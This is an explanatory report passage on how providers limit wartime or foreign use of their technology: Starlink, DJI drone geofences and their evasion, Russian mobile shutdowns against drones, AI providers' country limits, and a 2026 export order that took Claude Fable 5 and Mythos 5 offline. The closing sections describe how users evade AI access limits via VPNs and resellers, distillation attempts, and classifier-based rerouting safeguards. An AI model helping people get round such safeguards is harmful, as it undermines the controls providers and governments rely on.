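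Starshield was supposed to solve this problem by putting a government in charge. The October cap showed that government control does not guarantee an ally's access, which then depends on the ally's relations with Washington. The contract may settle who has the right to decide, but SpaceX still runs the satellites, so outsiders could not tell who had decided on the cap. In PBS News' *How Elon Musk gained so much power over U.S. security interests* (2026), a retired Air Force space officer discussed the same problem from the American side.

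Ukraine has no full replacement for Starlink. Kuragina expects the country to combine several kinds of communication with drones that can finish a mission without a pilot, because an independent satellite network would take years to build. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that other armed forces are also looking for alternatives.

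## Flight limits in DJI drones

DJI, a company in Shenzhen, China, makes most of the world's consumer drones. The limits on where and how high a drone can fly are software inside the drone, which takes its commands by radio from the pilot's controller. DJI therefore cannot cut off a drone it has sold the way SpaceX could cut off smuggled Starlink terminals, whose traffic had to pass through SpaceX's satellites.

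DJI dominates the market, so its limits could in principle affect most small drones. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* cites data from Dedrone, which sells drone-detection systems, showing that DJI made 83 per cent of the drones Dedrone detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025.

### How the limits work

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had rules for consumer drones. The drone compares its GPS position with a map of the zones (Fortune, 2015) and will not take off if it is inside one. A false GPS signal that makes a drone appear to be at an airport can therefore ground it, as the spoofing off Gaza was probably meant to do.

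DJI (2015) announced a new system, called GEO, that sorted places by risk and let users unlock some of them. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes a later version:

| Zone | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Will not take off inside the zone, and brakes and hovers at its edge |
| Altitude | Flies, but no higher than 60 or 150 metres |
| Authorization | Will not fly until the user unlocks the zone with a verified account |
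| Enhanced warning | Flies once the user confirms a pop-up message |

At a high-risk airport, the restricted zone extends 3 kilometres beyond each end of the runway. Drones can climb to 60 metres between 3 and 6.6 kilometres from the end of the runway, and to 150 metres between 6.6 and 15 kilometres.

To unlock an authorization zone, a user only had to verify an account with a payment card or mobile phone number. DJI did not check whether the user had permission to fly there, but investigators could use the record to trace the user if anything went wrong.

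DJI designed its geofencing system mainly to keep beginners from making mistakes. Brendan Schulman, its head of policy, said in 2015 that in most cases "strict geofencing is the wrong approach for this technology". The company opposed making geofences compulsory because it had found people flying with permission in almost every place that might need one. A compulsory geofence at an airport, for example, could block an authorized inspector as well as a trespasser.

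The security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted that the limits would stop anyone determined to break them. In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (2015), he compared them to digital rights management, the software meant to stop people copying films and music, and predicted that they would fail in the same ways. In both cases the user owns the machine that enforces the rule and has unlimited time to get around it. The comparison is fair for an army, but not for a hobbyist who doesn't know there is an airport nearby.

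### The zones over Iraq and Syria

The Islamic State, the armed group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, was the first to use consumer drones as weapons on a large scale. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, describes how the group attached plastic tubes and small motors to quadcopters so that they could drop grenades. By early 2017 these drones were a serious problem for Iraqi troops fighting to retake Mosul. An American general later said that 70 of them had been in the air within a single 24-hour period.

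In late February 2017, DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria without announcing them. The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* reports that Kevin Finisterre, an engineer at a counter-drone company, found them in a software update with time stamps from 24 to 27 February. Finisterre thought the dates matched the offensive then under way in western Mosul.

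It is unclear who asked for the zones. DJI's maps labelled them "special areas", and Vice News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons* reports that a spokeswoman did not say whether anyone had requested them. Rassler cites a Sky report that the American-led coalition had tried to cover all of Mosul with a no-fly zone for commercial drones, which suggests the coalition was involved.

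There is little sign that the zones reduced the attacks. Rassler puts the peak at 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in spring 2017, but the reports behind this figure date from 10 and 21 February, just before the zones appeared, so it is a poor measure of their effect. Better evidence comes from June, when a soldier near Raqqa, in Syria, told French journalists that drones bombed his position 15 or 16 times a day. This is one soldier's estimate for one place, but it shows that the group could still fly many drones there four months after the zones appeared.

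Drone sightings fell to seven in September 2017. By the end of that month the Islamic State had lost Mosul, and American aircraft had destroyed drone workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who ran the programme. In *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones*, Brown, Askonas and Allen (2020) attribute the decline to such strikes, the group's loss of territory and the US Army's counter-drone training, and do not mention DJI's zones. All three had worked for the Army unit whose methods they praise, so they may give the training too much credit. But the loss of territory and workshops explains a decline in the summer much better than a software change in February does.

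The zones had several weaknesses:

- **Other drones.** The National cites a survey that found 32 different models in use in Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State also built its own.
- **Altered or evaded software.** By early April, about five weeks after the update, the group had reportedly found ways around the limits. Rassler is not sure that they worked.
- **Drones without the update.** A drone that never connected to the internet kept its old map.

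In May 2017, DJI introduced a stricter rule that required owners to log in and activate their drones, which also loaded the rules for their country. Without activation, a drone sent back no live video and could fly only 50 metres away and 30 metres up. The Phantom 4, a popular model, could normally transmit more than three miles, about a hundred times as far. The no-fly zones depended on owners accepting an update they might not want, but this rule limited every drone until its owner activated it.

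But activation did not show where a drone would end up. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, investigated nine Islamic State drones and found sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. An Indian website sold one in August 2016. Someone activated it three months later, apparently in the United Kingdom, and it soon turned up in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. Rassler counts at least 16 companies in seven countries that sold drones or parts to Islamic State. Islamic State evidently kept buying drones after the zones appeared, because the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *ISIS’s use of drones in Syria and Iraq* describes a captured drone of a model that DJI released in April 2017.

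### What Ukraine asked for in March 2022

Three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote to DJI's founder, Frank Wang. In the letter, published by DroneXL (2022), Fedorov accused Russia of using DJI drones to guide missiles. He asked DJI to block all drones in Ukraine that had not been bought and activated there, including those bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. This would have been a whitelist, much like the one Fedorov announced for Starlink terminals four years later.

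DJI answered that it could not see where its users were. It could only offer a geofence over the whole country, which would apply to all DJI drones "no matter who is flying them". It added that the geofence was "not foolproof" because it would not work on drones whose owners did not go online to update them.

The geofence DJI offered would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Ukrainian pilots were using consumer drones to direct artillery at the Russian columns near Kyiv, and Russian troops who expected a geofence could have kept their drones offline. There is no sign that Ukraine accepted the offer.

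DJI's claim that it could do nothing more selective is harder to assess. Its drones had needed activation since 2017, so the company presumably had some record of where each one was activated. But DJI would have had to send an instruction to a drone already in Ukraine to act on that record, and a drone that stayed offline would not have received it. Country of purchase was also a weak clue to which army owned a drone, since either side could buy through third countries.

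### The tracking dispute

The letter also complained about AeroScope, a receiver that DJI sold to police forces and airports. Recent DJI drones constantly broadcast their position, speed and serial number, along with the pilot's location. An AeroScope can pick up these signals from up to 50 kilometres away. Police can use it to find someone who is flying dangerously at an airport, but enemy gunners can also use it to target pilots on a battlefield.

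DroneDJ reported accusations that DJI was giving Russia better access to AeroScope while Ukraine's units malfunctioned. DJI denied both claims. Russia did not need special access, because the drones broadcast to every receiver in range. DJI acknowledged in April 2022 that the signals were not encrypted, according to DroneXL (2023). Researchers later confirmed this, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* quotes one of them saying that "practically anyone" could read the locations with fairly simple methods.

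Pilots died as a result, though nobody seems to have published a count. A member of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian group that builds and flies drones, told RFE/RL that Russian forces had in some cases used AeroScope to find and kill Ukrainians. A spokesman for another unit said that Russian gunners could begin targeting its pilots within five or six minutes. Any civilian who flew a DJI drone near the front faced the same danger.

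DJI had told Fedorov that the broadcast "cannot be turned off". C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) reports that this was false and that researchers had shown this in 2018. In early May 2022, about ten weeks into the invasion, programmers released software that stopped the broadcast. Ukrainian units soon adopted it or similar programs, although not every pilot used them.

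DJI then seems to have tried to block the change. A drone researcher and a Ukrainian officer, both anonymous, told C4ISRNET that new drones with software resistant to it began to appear around June. DJI did not respond to the outlet's questions. The company may have wanted to protect a feature that police relied on rather than to help Russia, but pilots who received the new drones had to find another way to hide.

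Altered software also removed flight limits, and Russian units used it too. Documentation is poor on how many drones either army altered and how soon Russia began. On the Ukrainian side, though, the change did not take long once pilots' lives depended on it.

The tracking signal also gave Ukrainians a reason to build substitutes. Aerorozvidka developed its own drones largely because AeroScope could not detect them. Its R18, an eight-rotor drone that can drop up to 5 kilograms of explosives, first flew in 2019.

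### The sales halt and the resellers

DJI (2022) announced on 26 April that it would "temporarily suspend all business activities in Russia and Ukraine" while it reviewed its legal obligations. A spokesperson told Caixin that the review included China's Export Control Law (*Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine*, 2022). In another statement, quoted by Euronews (2022), DJI said the suspension was meant to help ensure that nobody used its drones to cause harm. The two reasons are compatible, but a company concerned mainly with the law might only stop its own sales, while one trying to keep its drones out of combat would also need to control what resellers and their customers did.

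After Russia invaded Ukraine, DJI suspended sales in both countries and said it was not making "a statement about any country" (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*).

The halt did not keep the drones away from the front. C4ISRNET quoted an analyst in October 2022 who called them "ubiquitous" there. By the Ukrainian officer's account, new drones arrived in June, so recently made stock was still reaching the army about two months after DJI stopped selling to Ukraine. The drones remained on sale almost everywhere else. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* noted in 2025 that anyone in the United States could buy a Mavic 3 Pro at the electronics chain Best Buy. Ukrainian forces used the same model for scouting and dropping grenades.

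There seems to be no reliable public count of the drones that reached either army through resellers. Volunteers could buy a few at a time in ordinary shops, which leaves no records to add up. The nine Islamic State drones are still among the few whose routes investigators have published in detail.

After Human Rights Watch reported on drones in Sudan's civil war, DJI replied that it had no authorised resellers there and was "in no way contributing to the conflict", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DJI responded*. That may well be true of DJI's own sales, but its drones reached Islamic State territory even though it had no authorised resellers there. Bellingcat's *Identifying Small Drones from Screenshots and Displays* (2024) listed DJI among the most popular makers of drones used in conflict zones.

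### The cost to other users

The National pointed out that the zones over Iraq and Syria also blocked aid groups, journalists and the forces fighting the Islamic State. Nobody seems to have recorded how many flights the zones prevented. They would have grounded an aid worker who kept the drone's software up to date and obeyed the rules, but might not have affected a fighter who did neither.

Outside war zones, the limits mainly caused delays. DJI's *GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool* explains that American pilots could get instant permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly near an airport, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. DJI said the delays were worst for emergency services. DJI's maps of airport zones also sometimes disagreed with the FAA's.

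### Why DJI replaced the limits with warnings

In January 2024, DJI began turning its no-fly zones into warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. It extended the change to the United States on 13 January 2025 and to the rest of the EU that month (DJI, 2025). Pilots near an airport now see an alert and can keep flying. On 17 November 2025, DJI announced that it would do the same in all remaining countries.

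DJI mainly argued that pilots, not manufacturers, are responsible for obeying the law. In more than a decade, regulators had never required geofences. Many had instead required drones to broadcast their identity so that police could find offenders, a system DJI compared to licence plates. DJI also said that the change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk".

Critics pointed to the timing of the American change. Congress was considering a ban on new DJI drones, and a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days earlier, on 9 January 2025. DJI denied any political motive, and the earlier change in Europe supports the denial. The collision is not a strong argument for the old system, which was in place that day and did not prevent it. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace, but a drone needed an internet connection before take-off to receive new restrictions.

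None of DJI's stated reasons concerns war, but its November announcement covered "all remaining No-Fly Zones", which would include any still in place over Iraq and Syria.

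## Russian mobile internet shutdowns against drones

Since May 2025 Russia has tried to stop Ukrainian drones by shutting down mobile internet service that both Russian civilians and some of the drones use. Unlike DJI's limits, which were software inside the drone that an army could alter, the shutdowns act on a network outside it. They have reached most of Russia's regions, including Siberia, and were continuing at the end of November 2026.

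### What a drone does with a SIM card

Most military drones never connect to a phone network. A long-range drone usually steers by its gyroscopes and by satellite navigation, which the enemy can jam. Meduza (2025) explains that both armies use mobile modems only as an extra, because the enemy can switch off phone masts.

A drone can use the mobile network to estimate its position if it picks up several masts and carries a map of them. It can also report its course over the network, so that planners learn where air defences stopped it and send the next drone another way. If it has a camera, it can send back video and let a pilot choose the target. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* describes how drones recovered during the war progressed from sending position reports to sending live pictures by early 2024.

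The video reaches the pilot late, as it does over a high-orbit satellite link, so the pilot will probably miss a moving truck but will find a parked aircraft much easier to hit.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked parked bombers at several Russian airbases with small drones launched from trucks nearby. The pilots were in Ukraine, thousands of kilometres from some of the targets. PolicyTracker relays a Russian account that they controlled the drones over the public 4G network. Open-source autopilot software kept the drones steady between delayed commands. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) gives Ukraine's own figures of 117 drones used and 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed.

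Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 is the best argument for the shutdowns, but it also shows how hard they are to time. Ukraine launched the drones from trucks so close to the air bases that they needed only minutes to reach the aircraft. Switching off the mobile masts at the first explosion would have been too late to stop the first drones, so a base can rely on this defence only if the network around it is always off.

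### From one parade to most of the country

The first large shutdown came before the airfield attack. According to the Internet Society, it began on 5 May 2025, lasted almost four days and was meant to protect the Victory Day parade in Moscow. The number of shutdowns began to rise steeply in mid-June.

The best counts come from Na Svyazi ("In Touch"), a Russian project that collects users' complaints and checks them with technical tools. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports the project's early figures, and Goble (2026), in *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025*, gives figures for the rest of that year. For 2026 there seems to be no monthly series, only counts of affected regions in The Moscow Times (2026) and in Antoniuk (2026), *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*.

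| Period | Shutdowns | Regions affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 10 in total | | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| May 2025 | 69 | | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| June 2025 | 662 | | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| July 2025 | 2,099 | | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| August 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 75 | Goble |
| Autumn 2025 | About 1,700 a month | About 56 a month | Goble |
| Early March 2026 | | 63 a day on average | The Moscow Times |
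| 21 September 2026 | | 59 on that day | Antoniuk |

The monthly figures add up to roughly the 11,900 shutdowns that Goble reports for 2025. They measure spread better than severity, because a shutdown in a few streets counts the same as one across a region, and most shutdowns were partial. Nizhny Novgorod had the most days affected, at 202, according to UNITED24 Media.

Shutdowns have not collapsed, although a newer count is much lower than earlier ones. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 incidents in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. That figure comes from Amnezia VPN (2026), which sells a tool for getting round blocks and infers outages from failed connections. Other monitors listed 59 restricted regions on a single day in the same five weeks.

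Central Moscow lost mobile internet for almost three weeks from 5 March 2026, and restrictions in St Petersburg began four days later. The authorities announced new restrictions in Moscow for 27 to 29 October, during two international summits. On 30 November the governor of Tyumen, in western Siberia, told residents that the limits there were a forced measure. He blamed the jamming equipment that protects factories from drones and said the equipment was effective "in certain cases", the local outlet Tyumen Region Today reported.

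### Who gives the order

During the March shutdown, three of the big mobile operators blamed "external restrictions" beyond their control. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) cites reporting that the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, sent operators lists of the masts to disable.

A law that President Putin signed on 20 February 2026 obliges operators to obey FSB orders to shut down the internet. Its sponsors had presented it as a way to protect against security threats and to protect operators from lawsuits. The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (2026) reports that parliament then deleted the reference to "security threats" and turned the FSB's "requests" into binding requirements. The power also covers phone calls, text messages and the post. A deputy minister had said that some of the wording was deliberately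 vague to "confuse enemies".

### The approved sites and the SIM-card delay

Since September 2025 the government has kept a whitelist of sites that should stay reachable during a shutdown. The first version had 57 sites, including state media, banks, the government services portal, large online shops and Max, the state-backed messaging app. The operators' filtering equipment inspects each connection and drops those to sites not on the list. By December the system worked in 57 of Russia's more than 80 regions, according to *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025).

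In principle, allowing only approved services separates drones from civilians much better than a full shutdown, because a pilot's server in Ukraine will not be on the list. But the masts stay on, so a drone can still use them to estimate its position. The list also includes messaging and social media services, and Help Net Security notes that some drones have sent video through messaging platforms, though there seem to be no reports of a drone doing this through an approved Russian service.

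A second measure, introduced in October 2025, blocked mobile data on foreign SIM cards for their first 24 hours on a Russian network. The 24 hours restarted whenever a traveller crossed a regional border or switched networks, according to The Record's *Russia blocks mobile internet for foreign SIM cards, citing drone threats*. A telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that only one of the four big operators, T2, could set a 24-hour timer, so on the other networks the block lasted for the whole visit.

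On 10 November the authorities extended the delay to Russian SIM cards that had just returned from abroad or had been offline for more than 72 hours. The owner can lift it early by solving an online puzzle, which a drone cannot do. But Meduza points out that Ukrainian agents could buy dozens of Russian SIM cards and unblock them by hand before an attack. The delay would therefore be more useful against drones that cross the border than against drones hidden in trucks inside Russia.

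### Which drones lose their link

The effect of a shutdown depends on what the drone was using the network for.

| Drone | Use of the mobile network | Likely effect of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range, flying to fixed coordinates | None | None |
| Long-range, with a modem for reports | Sends its position to planners | Still reaches the target, but planners learn less |
| Long-range, with a camera | Sends video to a pilot | Can hit known coordinates, but the pilot cannot choose a target |
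| Small, launched near the target | Carries video and commands | Falls back on its autopilot, or fails |

Meduza thinks most long-range drones belong in the first row. Bob Tollast, a land warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026), called the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" because Russia was accepting economic loss and disruption to civilians. He added that many Ukrainian drones have several ways to navigate, which reduces the shutdowns' effect. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) acknowledges that cutting mobile internet can push some drones off course and interrupt their video. These views are compatible because they concern different drones.

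Shutdowns have not closely matched the timing of drone attacks. The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compared at least 263 confirmed drone attacks between 1 May and 18 June 2025 with at least 200 shutdowns, and found that 26 regions with shutdowns had no reported attack. Some of those regions may have had alerts without attacks, but Na Svyazi says others had never declared a threat. Shutdowns may since have become more closely tied to alerts. A resident of the Vologda region told Pedler that since about March 2026, restrictions have usually started right after a drone alert, although they do not always end when the alert does.

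Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer, told Antoniuk that shutdowns "certainly" reduce attacks to some extent, but that the number of attacks has still grown. In June 2026 Moscow's mayor was reporting drones near the city almost daily. The increase does not prove that the shutdowns failed, because Ukraine could have been sending more drones for unrelated reasons, and more of them might have got through with the network on.

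No published study seems to separate the effect of shutdowns from the effects of guns, missiles and satellite jamming. Such a study would need a record of which mobile masts were off when each drone passed and what happened to the drone. Russia has this information or could collect it, but has not released it. Russia's strongest argument for the shutdowns is that it has reported no second attack like the one on its airfields in June 2025, but guards also began checking trucks for drones after that attack.

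### What it cost

The research group Top10VPN estimated that shutdowns in Russia lasted 37,166 hours in 2025 and cost $11.9 billion, or about $320,000 an hour. Such cost estimates depend heavily on how many sales are lost rather than delayed.

Estimates of the cost of the Moscow shutdown vary widely. Garvey (2026), in *Moscow’s Mobile Internet Is Back. But for How Long?*, reports a calculation of 4.8 billion roubles ($60 million) a day at the peak by the Internet Protection Society, a Russian group that opposes the shutdowns. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites 1 billion roubles a day. Over 19 days, the total would be between about $240 million and $1.1 billion, though the upper figure is too high because not every day was a peak day.

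Card machines and cash machines without a landline connection stopped working, and so did taxi apps. Taxi drivers in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don began waiting near open Wi-Fi. In Moscow, some lifts stopped because their emergency buttons used the mobile network. Kolomychenko writes that cash in circulation grew almost fivefold in three months. That is hard to believe for a whole country, and the figure may refer to the rate of growth.

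Mobile traffic fell by as much as 40 per cent in some regions in the first half of 2026, according to the Russian technology site CNews, and was still falling in October as users moved to public Wi-Fi. Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reports that state purchases of landline phones tripled in the first eight months of the year. Some Russians renamed their Wi-Fi networks to pass messages to relatives nearby.

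The medical harm from the shutdowns is poorly documented. Ukrinform's *Russia accelerates digital self-isolation* cites a Ukrainian intelligence report that parents could no longer follow their diabetic children's glucose levels remotely. Ukrainian intelligence has a reason to stress Russian hardship, but remote glucose monitoring does need an internet connection. Nobody seems to have counted delayed ambulances.

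The most serious harm is that people miss drone warnings. When drones hit a factory in Izhevsk in 2025, killing three people and injuring 35, no siren sounded, and the shutdown kept residents from reading warnings on Telegram, the country's most popular messaging app. Na Svyazi argued that a timely warning could have saved the victims. The missing siren was at least as much to blame, but when officials leave sirens off, people depend on their phones. Even approved apps can fail to deliver alerts, because their notifications pass through Google servers that are not on the approved list. In Cheboksary in September 2026, some people received no alerts and others received dozens of identical ones.

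### Security or censorship

Russia had a real security reason for the shutdowns. Ukraine used Russia's mobile network to attack Russian bombers, and Ukrainian commanders have considered similar limits on their own networks. Home internet mostly kept working, which suggests that stopping people from reading banned sites was not the only aim.

But the government sets conditions for staying on the approved list that have no obvious connection to drones. Security bodies help choose what goes on the list, and Mediazona reports that banks lost their places for refusing to install FSB surveillance equipment. In spring 2026 the digital ministry told large internet companies to block customers who used VPNs, which hide the sites a person visits, or risk losing their own places.

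Russian authorities slowed Telegram outside the war zone, although air-defence crews used it to share drone sightings, as Kolomychenko describes. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, treats the shutdowns and the pressure on Telegram as one campaign against independent sources of information. When Russians tried to protest on 29 March, officials in at least 40 cities refused permission, giving reasons such as snow and tree inspections.

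The shutdowns most likely began as a defence against drones and gave the government a filtering system that it also wanted for other purposes, so they are less likely to end with the war. Kolomychenko doubted in 2025 that approved lists would become permanent everywhere, because Russia has more than 6 million businesses and many depend on foreign servers. The authorities have promised to restore mobile internet in parts of the Ulyanovsk region when the war ends.

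### What Ukraine did with its own network

Russian drones have also carried Ukrainian SIM cards. About three and a half years into the war, Andrii Hnatov, the chief of Ukraine's General Staff, said the country might restrict 4G and 5G in certain areas during attacks. He said this would limit quality but would not be "a disruption of mobile communications", according to The Express Tribune.

Slowing a mobile network can disrupt a drone's video feed while leaving calls and text alerts working. A source in Ukraine's General Staff told an outlet quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's General Staff considers turning off mobile network during alarm* that slowing the network made sense against drones that a pilot steers by video, but that drones without cameras need little speed. The source also said existing countermeasures were enough for now.

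Ukrainian specialists say their side can also block a SIM card while the drone carrying it is in flight. Meduza suggests the method may identify cards that move between cell towers at several hundred kilometres per hour, much as SpaceX's speed limit identifies fast-moving Starlink terminals. This would leave almost everyone on the ground connected, but nobody has published how well it works. It is also unclear how often Ukraine has slowed its networks.

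## Country limits on AI models and the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

A mobile operator knows which mast a phone is using, so it can slow the network in one district without affecting the next. A company that runs an AI model over the internet knows much less precisely where its users are. Even so, the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refuse service in some countries. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep two models from every foreigner in the world, but the company could not tell which of its users were foreigners.

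### Lists of supported countries

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* covers most of the world but leaves out China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The missing countries are mostly American rivals or targets of American sanctions. The list does not track current wars, since people in Israel, Palestine, Lebanon, Sudan, Yemen and Myanmar may all use ChatGPT. Anthropic's terms of service also exclude some regions, including China.

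To enforce such a list, a provider has to work with clues, and each one makes mistakes in both directions.

| Check | What it shows | Who gets past it | Whom it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Anyone who relays traffic through another country with a VPN | Travellers |
| Phone number | Which country issued the number | Anyone who buys or borrows a foreign SIM card | Migrants who kept their old number |
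| Payment card | Where the bank is | Users of a free version, and customers of a reseller | Migrants who kept their old bank |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | Firms that hide their owners | Staff with no link to the parent company's government |

OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who pays with a method from a country it doesn't support. Customers may also have trouble logging in while they travel. Some still see an error after they get home, and OpenAI advises them to clear their cookies, which suggests that the location check relies partly on data stored in the browser.

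Anthropic added the ownership check in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies were still reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and that the Chinese government could compel them to share data or help its intelligence services. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the rule excludes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. An investor with 49 per cent can still have a great deal of influence, and a firm may conceal who owns it.

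### When OpenAI left out Ukraine

The closest thing to a wartime limit on an AI model came in late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT but did not offer it anywhere in Ukraine. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister quoted by the Ukrainian site Sundries, said that sanctions required OpenAI to block Crimea and the two Russian-backed "republics" in the east, and that the company could not distinguish customers there from other Ukrainians. OpenAI's statement, quoted by Vice, cited only "conditions in certain countries". Mykhailo Fedorov, who had asked DJI to block Russian drones that spring, publicly appealed to OpenAI to give Ukrainians access.

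OpenAI later did so. When the iPhone app reached Ukraine, The Gaze noted that it was available "with some exceptions" and guessed that these were the occupied territories. OpenAI's list still includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions", so the company has probably found a way to separate the two areas, though it has not explained how. If the guess is right, OpenAI is denying service to part of a war zone, but because of sanctions law, not fear that soldiers would use ChatGPT.

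### How well country limits hold

Many scientists in excluded countries seem to have used ChatGPT in its first year anyway. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated this from the wording of papers posted online before peer review, because early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words. Among 15,299 papers, after allowing for subject and month, the share with signs of ChatGPT was 2.2 percentage points higher in countries without access than in countries with it. In the study's smaller "clean" sample of 2,220 papers, the share was 2.1 points lower in countries without access, but the difference was not statistically significant.

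The claim that scientists used ChatGPT more where it was unavailable therefore depends on the sample. But an effective limit would have brought use close to zero, and in the larger sample use was clearly not close to zero. The method cannot distinguish use of ChatGPT from use of a similar chatbot or help from a co-author abroad. The results also concern the first generation of ChatGPT, before providers had much practice in blocking people.

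Anthropic's exclusion of China evidently did not keep state-backed hackers from getting accounts either. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

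Rival AI developers may also have got past the country limits. When Anthropic released a new model in June 2026, it wrote that it had found large-scale attempts to build competing models in authoritarian countries through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It did not name the developers or explain how they had reached Claude, and it has an interest in portraying its rivals as copyists. If its claim is right and some of the developers were in countries it excludes, the limits did not keep them out.

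Country limits probably do more to stop companies from openly building products on a foreign model than to stop people who are willing to hide their location. RTÉ reports that some people in China use ChatGPT or Claude through a VPN. It also reports that the absence of ChatGPT encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own models.

### One model, two versions

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Both are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which is useful to people who defend computer networks and to people who attack them. Fable 5 has extra safeguards to keep the public from using that ability.

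The main safeguard is a set of safety classifiers that run alongside the model. If they flag an exchange as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the system passes the request from Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In its technical report on the two models, Anthropic found that the switch left Fable 5 performing about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

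Routing requests to a weaker model is a form of degradation based on the subject of the question, not the user's location. Users in Kyiv and Chicago who ask about the same software flaw both get an answer from the weaker model. The classifier's mistakes also do less harm than they would if flagged requests were refused, because a student who is wrongly flagged still gets help from a capable model.

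Anthropic accepted frequent mistakes when it set the classifiers to catch requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker and the classifiers rerouted 5 per cent of all sessions, they would reroute 500 sessions to stop one attacker. Anthropic filtered biology more broadly and sent most requests on the subject to Opus 4.8.

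People with a legitimate need for the full model have to apply for it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This is a whitelist, like the one for Starlink in Ukraine, but it determines how much of the service each user gets rather than whether they get any.

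### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, reports that Anthropic needed a licence before it could let foreign nationals anywhere use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

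The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. That made the usual country checks almost useless, because an internet address can show where someone is but not their nationality. Blocking every connection from abroad would have cut off Americans in Paris and still let a French person in Boston use the models. Anthropic could in principle have asked its users for passports, but not in one evening for what it described as hundreds of millions of people. Facing criminal penalties for mistakes, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

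Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, finds it plausible that officials meant to stop Fable 5 for Americans too and used export law because it was the tool they had. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If that is accurate, the letter followed a failed request. Two months earlier, by contrast, Planet had agreed without any order to withhold its satellite images of the Gulf.

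### The "is informed" letter

American export rules normally work through published lists. A company looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. The law also lets the Commerce Department tell an individual company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for particular sales, even if no published rule applies. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once.

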